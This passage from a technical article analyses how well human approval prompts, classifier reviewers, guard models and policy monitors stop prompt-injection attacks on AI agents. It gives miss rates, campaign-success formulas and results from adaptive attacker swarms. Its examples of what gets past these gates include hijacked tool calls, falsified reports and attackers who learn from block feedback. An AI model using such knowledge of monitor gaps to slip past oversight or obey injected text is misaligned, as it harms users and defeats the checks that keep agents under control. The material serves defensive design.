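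Signing in advance interrupts the user less often but gives an attacker more freedom. Suppose a user authorises one pair of running shoes for up to $120. A hostile web page can't make the agent spend $500 under that mandate, but it might get the agent to buy a poor pair for $119. The signature proves that the user accepted the conditions, and narrower conditions reduce the possible loss.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

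Claude Code users approve almost all permission prompts. In its post on building auto mode, Anthropic reported that they accepted 93%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%. But when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time.

To measure how attentive reviewers are, a researcher has to include requests that everyone should refuse. The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. The difference in approval rates between plans and single commands doesn't prove it either, since users may reject a plan because they would prefer another approach.

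Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it was measuring.

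Testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain the drop, if people stopped reading the warnings because previous ones didn't matter. But testers who got through more than 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say that it assigned the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

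The low catch rate also calls for some caution, because Anthropic was testing the product that replaces these prompts, and the testers had no code or money of their own at risk. A developer working on a company's live database might read the prompts more carefully. But the test commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and a real attacker would try to make a command look ordinary. Without better evidence, a builder shouldn't assume that a routine prompt will stop most attacks.

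Frequent prompts also lead users to remove the gate. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed all Python or Node commands, which can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. If attacks were spread evenly over sessions, a quarter of them would go unchecked even if reviewers caught every attack in the other sessions.

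OpenAI found a similar problem in its internal use of Codex, where a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that begins with "python". OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises users who get too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, so that ordinary work fits inside it. This is safer than teaching a reviewer to keep approving exceptions, as long as the wider sandbox still excludes anything that could do serious harm.

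### Replacing the person with a classifier

Both companies now let a model answer most approval requests. Claude Code's auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. Read-only tools and edits inside the project run without review. For most other actions, a classifier quickly decides whether to allow or block them, and it reasons at more length only about actions it would block. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

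The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. This keeps hostile web text away from the classifier and prevents the agent from persuading it to approve an action. It also means the classifier can't check some details. If the agent wants to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the ID came from a search or the agent made it up.

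Codex can have a separate agent review requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox covered 9,280 of them. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone in manual mode, but the reviewer approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

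The published miss rates vary greatly with the test:

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's classifier | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Claude Code's classifier | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code's classifier | The dangerous commands from the tester study | 11.0% |
| Codex's reviewer | Synthetic actions beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% |
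| Codex's reviewer | Synthetic injections that run code, leak secrets or upload data | 0.7% |
| Paid testers | The dangerous commands from the tester study | 86.4% |

Only the two rows from the tester study compare a model with people on the same commands. The 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. For Codex, adding destructive deletions and data tampering to the injection test raised the miss rate from 0.7% to 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues argue that most of these extra misses weren't serious enough to block.

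False alarms are rarer. Claude Code's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's users had approved, and the users may have been wrong to approve some of the rest.

An independent test found a much higher miss rate. *Measuring the Permission Gate* gave Claude Code tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% across 128 such scenarios. Many of the missed actions were file edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. The 81% measures the whole permission system on deliberately difficult cases, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, but it does show that the miss rate depends heavily on which actions reach the reviewer.

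In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had told the agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change). The classifier took this vague request as permission to force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. People can make the same mistake if the display shows only the general purpose of an action, so an approval request should state which part can't be undone.

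Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts against each model succeeded. Without auto mode or permission prompts, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so this test provides almost no evidence of what the classifier adds. OpenAI's reviewer had a clearer effect, reducing the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 69%, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with automatic review. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, not against the classifier or OpenAI's reviewer.

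Among real Claude Code sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of work they did in each. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

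### Asking only when a guard objects

A system can also use a model to decide when to ask the user. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose this for web-browsing agents in *WebAgentGuard*. A small guard model examines each page while the agent chooses its next action. If the guard finds an injection, the user decides whether the action runs, and a refusal ends the task. Otherwise, the action runs without confirmation.

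Suppose that a share *p* of all actions are attacks. The guard misses an attack with probability *m*. If the guard does raise an alarm, the user wrongly approves the attack with probability *r*. An attack gets through if the guard misses it, or if the guard catches it and the user approves it anyway:

share of all actions that are successful attacks = *p* × (*m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*)

Dividing by *p* gives the residual success rate. With the invented values *p* = 0.5, *m* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.3, this rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, and successful attacks make up 0.185 of all actions.

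If the system asked about every action instead, the guard's misses would no longer matter and the result would be *p* × *r*. With the same user, that is 0.15, which is better than 0.185. But the user would have to answer many more requests, and if that raised *r* from 0.3 to 0.5, the result would be 0.25 and selective asking would be safer. The two designs are equally safe if asking every time raises *r* to 0.37.

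In the example, lowering *r* helps more than lowering *m*. The residual success rate can't fall below *r*, however good the guard is, because the user can overrule every alarm. Cutting *m* from 0.1 to 0.016 lowers the rate only from 0.37 to about 0.31, while halving *r* to 0.15, with *m* still at 0.1, lowers it to 0.235.

The value 0.016 corresponds to the larger WebAgentGuard model, which detected 98.4% of 500 test pages with injections. It raised no false alarms on 500 harmless pages. GPT-5 generated both the training and the test pages, and the injections came from the same source, so the test favoured the model. On other benchmarks, Chen, Cao and colleagues report an average detection rate of over 90%, which is closer to the example's *m* of 0.1.

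False alarms determine how many confirmation requests the user receives. Prompt-Guard-1, an older guard, detected 93.4% of the injected pages in the same test, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 405 of the 500 harmless ones. A system that used it to decide when to ask would interrupt the user on about four out of five ordinary pages, which is little better than asking every time.

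When a guard is more precise, a larger share of its confirmation requests concern real attacks. Suppose ten of 10,000 actions are attacks, and the guard catches nine of them and flags 1% of the harmless actions. The user gets about 109 requests, and about one in 12 concerns an attack. If the system asked about every action, only one in 1,000 requests would. People have more reason to read carefully with the guard, so *r* may be lower, but a builder has to measure it with the actual prompts.

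Under WebAgentGuard's rule, the guard checks the current page, but the agent also has earlier pages in memory. If the guard misses an injection on one page and the agent acts on it three pages later, the later page may be clean, so the guard would raise no alarm. The detection rate doesn't capture this gap. For this formula, *m* should be the share of harmful actions that run without an alarm, which could be higher than the share of hostile pages the guard misses.

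### Who should have the last word

Anthropic's tester study contains enough information to compare several ways of combining a person with a classifier. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that it allowed. The remaining counts follow:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
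| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If each tester's and classifier's decision stayed the same, four possible gates would give these results:

| Rule | Dangerous commands that run | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides every time | 910 | 86.4% |
| The classifier decides every time | 116 | 11.0% |
| The person decides when the classifier objects | 916 | 87.0% |
| Both must approve | 110 | 10.4% |

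WebAgentGuard's rule, in the third row, does no better than the person alone, because the testers approved 85% of the commands that the classifier would have blocked. The calculation probably underestimates this rule, because the testers saw routine prompts, whereas a WebAgentGuard user would see a request only after the guard had detected a problem, and the request could mention that problem. Letting the user overrule the classifier can't make the system safer than keeping every block, but it does let the user approve legitimate actions that the classifier blocked by mistake.

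Requiring both approvals gives the lowest rate, but the person adds very little. Of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, the testers caught six, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. The difference could be due to chance, but it may mean that commands that look harmless to the classifier also tend to look harmless to people. If so, multiplying the two miss rates would underestimate how many attacks get past both, just as it can with two decoders.

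How hard it should be to overrule the classifier depends on how much harm a mistake could do. If the user can easily reverse an action, it may be reasonable to let them overrule the classifier with one click. Anthropic makes overruling harder for actions that auto mode is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The extra effort makes a reflexive approval less likely, and users face it only for these actions.

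## Estimating what still gets through over repeated attempts

In Anthropic's tester study, about one dangerous command in ten would have run even when a person and a classifier both had to approve it. That rate is for a single attempt, and an attacker whose first e-mail fails can send another. A builder therefore has to estimate how often a whole campaign succeeds and how much damage it can do.

### From one attempt to a campaign

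Let *p* be the residual success rate for one attempt, so that the attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
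| 5% | 40% | 99% | about 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | about 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

When *k* × *p* is small, the attacker's chance of at least one success is about *k* × *p*, so halving the success rate per attempt helps about as much as halving the number of attempts. To keep that chance below 5% over 100 attempts, the builder needs a *p* of about 0.05%, or one success in 2,000 attempts.

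An attacker can spread attempts across many users. Someone who sends the same hostile e-mail to 10,000 people makes 10,000 attempts and, at *p* = 0.1%, can expect about ten successes. A limit on attempts per user would not stop this, because each user receives only one e-mail.

### When attempts fail together

The formula overstates the risk if some targets are much harder than others. Suppose an attack works half the time against one agent in ten and never against the other nine, so its average success rate is 5%. For a randomly chosen agent, the formula gives a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 99% chance in 100, but the actual chance is about 10% in both cases.

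A tester can avoid this error by applying the formula to each target separately and averaging the results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does this for jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get past a model's safeguards.

Attempts may also resemble each other because automated attackers reuse whatever worked before. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a comparison of two attack tools. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282, but a model trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack than one trained on RL-Hammer's. At worst, the first model was hijacked on 19 of 40 test tasks and the second on 11.

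The test was small and used tasks the researchers already knew to be vulnerable. They attribute the result partly to repetition, since a tool required to vary its attempts may only change capital letters or add irrelevant text. If so, thousands of failed attempts in a security test may represent only a few different attacks.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (November 2026) shows the effect of resending a prompt. Aljumaily and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weights model, to summarise documents that contained an instruction to make a harmless tool call. They tried six phrasings of the instruction and sampled each 24 times. The most effective phrasing claimed that the document's owner required the call, and it worked 50% of the time. An "urgent system notice" worked 4% of the time.

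An attacker who uses the best phrasing has a calculated success rate of 86.1% after three attempts and 99.6% after ten. If the attacker keeps resending one prompt, the rate after ten attempts is 93.6%, about the same as for four independent attempts. Some prompts with that phrasing worked better than others, so resending a weak one helps the attacker less than trying a new one.

These figures are calculated from single-attempt results, since nobody ran the three-attempt or ten-attempt campaigns. With only 24 samples, the 95% interval for the 50% rate runs from 31% to 69%. This uncertainty matters less over ten attempts, because even a 31% rate gives about a 98% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent.

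### Multi-attempt results for recent models

Anthropic reports results for several attempts in its system cards, the safety documents it releases with its models. VentureBeat compared four developers' documents from spring 2026 and found that OpenAI gave a single score and that Google and Meta gave no multi-attempt results.

The figures in the next table come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a VentureBeat article on Opus 4.6, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column is the formula's result for the single-attempt rate.

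| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | about 100% |
| Opus 4.8, injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

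In every row, repeated attempts added less than they would have if they were independent. For Opus 4.6, 200 attempts achieved about as much as eight independent ones would. For Opus 4.5, the formula's estimate was nearly right for ten attempts but far too high for 100, probably because attacks had already succeeded in the easier scenarios. A builder who has only a single-attempt rate can use the formula as a rough upper estimate, as long as the attacker doesn't improve.

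The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. Without extra safeguards, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it controlled a screen, safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts only to 57.1%. A result from one kind of agent is therefore a poor guide to another, even if both run the same model.

Opus 5 did better than the other models in its comparison. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most robust non-Claude model, and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that single attempts against Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time on average in OpenAI's own tests. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 32% of the time. TechRepublic warns that such rates describe OpenAI's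 test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 browser agents in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. With 129 independent scenarios, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is still 2.3%. This good result therefore can't show that the rate is low enough for thousands of attempts.

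iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports independent tests of newer models by the security company Gray Swan. Within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, and Nvidia's open-weights Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the 15 attacks were different, which makes the test more informative than resending one prompt.

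Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also gives per-attempt success rates from a red-teaming competition in November 2026, ranging from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron. Gray Swan's competitions collect jailbreaks as well as injections, so these rates don't describe injections alone.

### Attackers who learn from failures

The formula can understate the risk if each failure helps the attacker improve the next attempt. With a different success rate for each attempt, the chance of at least one success is:

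1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*<sub>k</sub>)

If the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and the chance rises by one percentage point with each later attempt, the attacker has about a 43% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. If the chance stays at 1% per attempt, the total is about 10%.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) tested this kind of attacker at Google DeepMind. In each of 100 synthetic scenarios, the attacker had to make an agent call a tool unrelated to the user's task. For example, an agent booking a tutoring session might receive hidden text that leads it to record someone's blood pressure. An attack succeeded only if the agent called the attacker's chosen tool with almost exactly the intended arguments.

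Sixteen attacking agents worked in eight teams. Each agent could test 20 texts, for a total of 320. After each test, the agent saw a score and the target's response. Agents could also read notes from their team, summaries of other teams' notes, and a list of the best texts so far.

With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the swarm beat Argon itself in 13% of scenarios within 150 tests and 34% within 320. It beat Gemini 3.8 Flash in 66% of scenarios within 150 tests and 90% within 320. Weaker Gemini attackers had almost no success against Argon within 150 tests. A description of an attacker should therefore include its capability as well as its number of attempts, because a more capable attacker succeeds much more often in the same number.

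The larger number of attempts could by itself explain the gap between Argon's 34% here and its 2.3% in Gray Swan's test. This test allowed 320 attempts, while Gray Swan's allowed 15. At a constant rate per attempt, 2.3% after 15 attempts would become about 39% after 320. The tests also used different scenarios, so this comparison can't separate the effect of learning from that of making more attempts.

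A better comparison comes from runs in which Kurakin and colleagues varied only the attacker's memory. In one condition, the attacker began every scenario with no stored strategies. In the other, it began the first scenario with none but saved a description of each new successful strategy for later scenarios. The table shows the attacker's success against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 tests.

| Attacker | No stored strategies | Strategies saved between scenarios |
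|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65% | 95% |

An attacker can therefore use what it learns from one victim against the next, even if it gets few attempts at each. The attacker also did better when it could read the target's reasoning. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, success against Gemini 4 Argon rose from 0% to 8%. A gate should probably reveal as little as possible to outside parties about why it blocked a command, since a confirmation score or detailed explanation would help the attacker revise the next attempt.

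These experiments had no agreement or confirmation gate, and the researchers switched off Gemini's external defences. The goals were also harmless, which gave a model one less reason to refuse. The results are useful evidence about *P*(*A*), the chance of fooling the first decoder, but we can't use them to estimate how often the swarm would complete a payment behind a gate.

Other trained attackers also outperform fixed texts. OpenAI's GPT-Red, which learns by attacking models that are also learning to resist it, succeeded on 84% of new scenarios against GPT-5.1. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that people succeeded on a small share of the same scenarios. *IterInject* (2026) reports 635 successes in 992 cases against four models, 616 more than the initial texts achieved without revision.

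Feedback doesn't always help the attacker, however. In the first experiments in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ten adaptive attempts did no better than ten independent repeats of the first step. Training agents on a wider variety of attacks can also make revision much less productive. Help Net Security reports that agents trained this way resisted at least 90% of the attacks on 40 known weak spots, even after about 250 rewrites per attack. A builder should measure a whole campaign by a strong attacker rather than assume a standard correction for the attacker's learning.

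### Limiting approval requests

An attacker can also make repeated attempts on the person who approves actions. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated this with an invented reviewer, so the results depend on their assumptions about attention and fatigue. In their model, the chance that the reviewer catches an unauthorised action is:

*h* = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93<sup>*j*</sup>

Here *L*, the average number of approval requests in an ordinary task, represents fatigue from routine work. The count *j* covers the attacker's earlier attempts and earlier requests in the same episode. At 0.6 requests per ordinary task, the reviewer catches 74% of unauthorised actions at first and 36% after ten earlier requests.

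The simulated attacker controls the model completely and tries every attack in a library. With human approval as the only defence, it got a severe action through, such as running a shell command or changing a machine's settings, in 100% of episodes. Even without reviewer fatigue, when the catch rate stayed at 90%, the attacker succeeded in 92.6% of episodes. Repeated attempts alone therefore explain most of the failure, and about 25 independent requests with a 10% miss rate would produce about the same rate of success.

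A fixed limit on requests per episode reduces the attacker's chances. After that many requests, the system denies all further ones without asking anyone.

| Requests before automatic denial | Episodes with a severe action | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No limit | 100.0% | 99.5% |

A limit of two lowers the task completion rate by only 0.1 percentage points, while a limit of one lowers it by 4.1, presumably because some legitimate tasks need two approvals. All of these tasks have at most three planned steps, so the same limits would probably disrupt a long coding session much more.

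The formula gives a rough check on the table. If every request concerned a severe action, the reviewer would miss at least one of them in 26% of episodes with one request, 49% with two, 81% with four and 99% with eight. The simulated rates are somewhat lower, probably because the attacker wastes some requests on less severe actions.

The protection from the limit depends on the reviewer's first few decisions. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, far below the 74% in the simulation. At that rate, an attacker's first request would get through about 86% of the time. A careful reviewer who rarely sees requests might do much better, but the builder has to measure this before relying on the limit.

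An attacker may also be able to start a new episode and get a fresh allowance. If each episode has a 17.3% chance of a severe action, ten independent episodes have an 85% chance of at least one. A daily limit for the account would stop new episodes from resetting the allowance, but the attacker could then use it up and stop the user from approving anything. The simulation doesn't cover attacks that aim to block the user's work.

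### What gets past a policy monitor

If a policy monitor's rules forbid a payment, the hundredth request for that payment fails for the same reason as the first. An attacker can succeed only by finding an action that the rules allow or a mistake in how the monitor applies them.

Aljumaily and colleagues tested monitors with two open-weights models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The agents worked on 13 tasks with simulated tools, and the researchers ran 156 attack episodes per model against each defence. The strictest monitor, called task-bound, allows only the calls and arguments that the user's task requires. It also blocks outgoing messages that would leak confidential data.

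| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 22% |
| Task-bound monitor | 1.3% | 7.7% |

With the task-bound monitor in place, the smaller model still proposed the attacker's call in 64% of episodes and the larger one in 84%, so the low success rates come from the monitor rather than the models' resistance.

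The simple and hardened checks look equally good here because the attacks used fixed arguments. Their results differ when an attacker varies the arguments, for example by adding an outside address to a list of permitted recipients or writing a file path that leads out of the permitted folder. Of 33 effective variants, the simple checks would admit 18, the hardened checks six and the task-bound monitor one. In a simulated campaign of up to 25 attempts, an attacker who tried such variants got past the simple checks 84.6% of the time and the hardened ones 30.8%.

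All 14 attacks that got past the task-bound monitor in the real-model runs came from one task. The user had asked for a report on pressure readings, and the injected text told the agent to put false information in it. The agent then used the permitted tool to write the permitted file, so the monitor had no rule to apply. Each model had 12 episodes of this task, and the attack worked in two of them with the smaller model and in all 12 with the larger one.

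Repeated attempts gained the attacker little once the monitor had restricted the available actions. Using each task's measured rate, the researchers calculated that the attacker's success against the larger model would stay at about 8% after one, three or ten attempts. With a warning in the agent's prompt instead, success would rise from 77% to 85%. The rise would be much larger if every task had a 77% success rate, but the warning stopped the attack every time on some tasks.

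The monitor raised the smaller model's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 50% to 71%, because it blocked many of the unauthorised calls that this model made even without an attack. The larger model completed 99% with or without the monitor.

Several features of the test make the 1.3% and 7.7% figures poor predictions for a frontier model. The attacks were fixed, and the two models are small and easily fooled. The researchers wrote all 13 tasks and gave the monitor the same list of authorised actions that they used to judge success, so its near-perfect record on other tasks is partly a result of the design. Their scoring counted a false report only if it contained an exact phrase, so it could miss one worded differently. A frontier model might reject more injections, but people give such models broader tasks, like "answer my mail", for which nobody can write a complete list of permitted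 calls in advance.

### Weighting successes by severity

A success rate treats a false sentence in a report the same as a leaked password. Aljumaily and colleagues therefore rate the severity of each action from 0 to 10, take the score of the worst action executed in each episode, and average these scores over all episodes. An episode with no unauthorised action scores zero. Writing a file scores 3, sending an e-mail 5, running a shell command 8, changing a machine's settings 9, and sending out confidential data 10.

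The task-bound monitor compares better with no defence when attacks are weighted by severity. In the simulation with a fully compromised model, the monitor reduced the share of episodes with a successful attack by 77%, from 100% to 23.1%. Average severity per episode fell further, by 93%, from 10 to 0.69, because every attack that still succeeded had a severity of 3 (0.231 × 3 = 0.69).

In the same simulation, having a person review permitted actions after the agent had read untrusted content lowered the average severity from 0.69 to 0.26 and required 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task. These figures again assume the invented reviewer, and a real one would have to notice that a plausible report was false.

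The scale is a matter of judgement. A false pressure report gets only a 3, although an operator who believes it might leave a dangerous machine running. In the average, one action rated 9 also counts the same as three rated 3, which may not match the real losses. For an agent that makes payments, the builder could replace the ratings with amounts of money.

### A combined estimate

These quantities fit into one calculation. Suppose the system sends every command that both decoders agree on to a confirmation gate, which lets through a share *c* of the unauthorised ones. The earlier joint-hit formula then gives the success rate per attempt:

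*p* = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × *c*

If a successful attack has severity *S*, the expected severity of a campaign is:

*S* × [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>]

In a hypothetical system, an injection succeeds against the first model 5% of the time, the second model follows it in 60% of those cases, and the confirmation gate misses 10% of the resulting commands. The probability that a single attempt succeeds is *p* = 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.003, or an average of three successes in 1,000 attempts. Over 100 independent attempts, the attacker has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. If the severity of a success is 8, the expected severity is about 2.1.

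The next table changes one factor at a time and leaves the others at these values. Most of the ranges come from results described earlier. The tests behind them differ, so the table is a sensitivity check and not a forecast.

| Factor | Range | Chance that the campaign succeeds | Expected severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model fooled, P(*A*) | 0.2% to 17.8% | 1.2% to 66% | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| Second model agrees, P(*B* given *A*) | 44% to 100% | 20% to 39% | 1.6 to 3.2 |
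| Confirmation misses the attack, *c* | 0.7% to 86.4% | 2.1% to 93% | 0.2 to 7.4 |
| Number of attempts, *k* | 1 to 320 | 0.3% to 62% | 0.02 to 4.9 |
| Severity, *S* | 3 to 10 | 26% | 0.8 to 2.6 |

The confirmation miss rate has the largest effect on the campaign's chance of success. Its low value is the miss rate of Codex's automatic reviewer on one set of synthetic injections, and its high value is the miss rate of Anthropic's testers on obviously dangerous commands. The choice of second model has the smallest effect, because even the best value in this range only reduces the joint hit rate to 44% of the first model's. A second decoder that rarely followed the same attacks would have a much larger effect.

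The ranking of the factors comes from the width of their ranges, not from the formula. Halving any one of the first four factors lowers the campaign's chance of success from 26% to about 14%. Halving the severity leaves that chance unchanged but halves the expected severity. A builder can therefore start with whichever factor is easiest to reduce. Limiting attempts alone would keep the chance of success in this example below 5% only if the attacker were stopped after 17 attempts.

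As with the two decoders, the confirmation miss rate must be estimated from the commands that reach that stage, not from dangerous commands in general. Assuming that attempts are independent can also make the estimate too high or too low. If the gate always misses the same kind of command, resending a blocked command won't get it through, but an attacker who discovers the kind it misses can succeed almost every time.

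A policy monitor can limit the damage even when the attacker has unlimited attempts. Without one, the expected severity in this example approaches 8 as attempts continue. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, the task-bound monitor left openings in three of the 13 tasks, each with a severity of 3. If the rules are complete and the severity ratings are right, the average severity across the 13 tasks can't exceed 0.69, however often the attacker tries.
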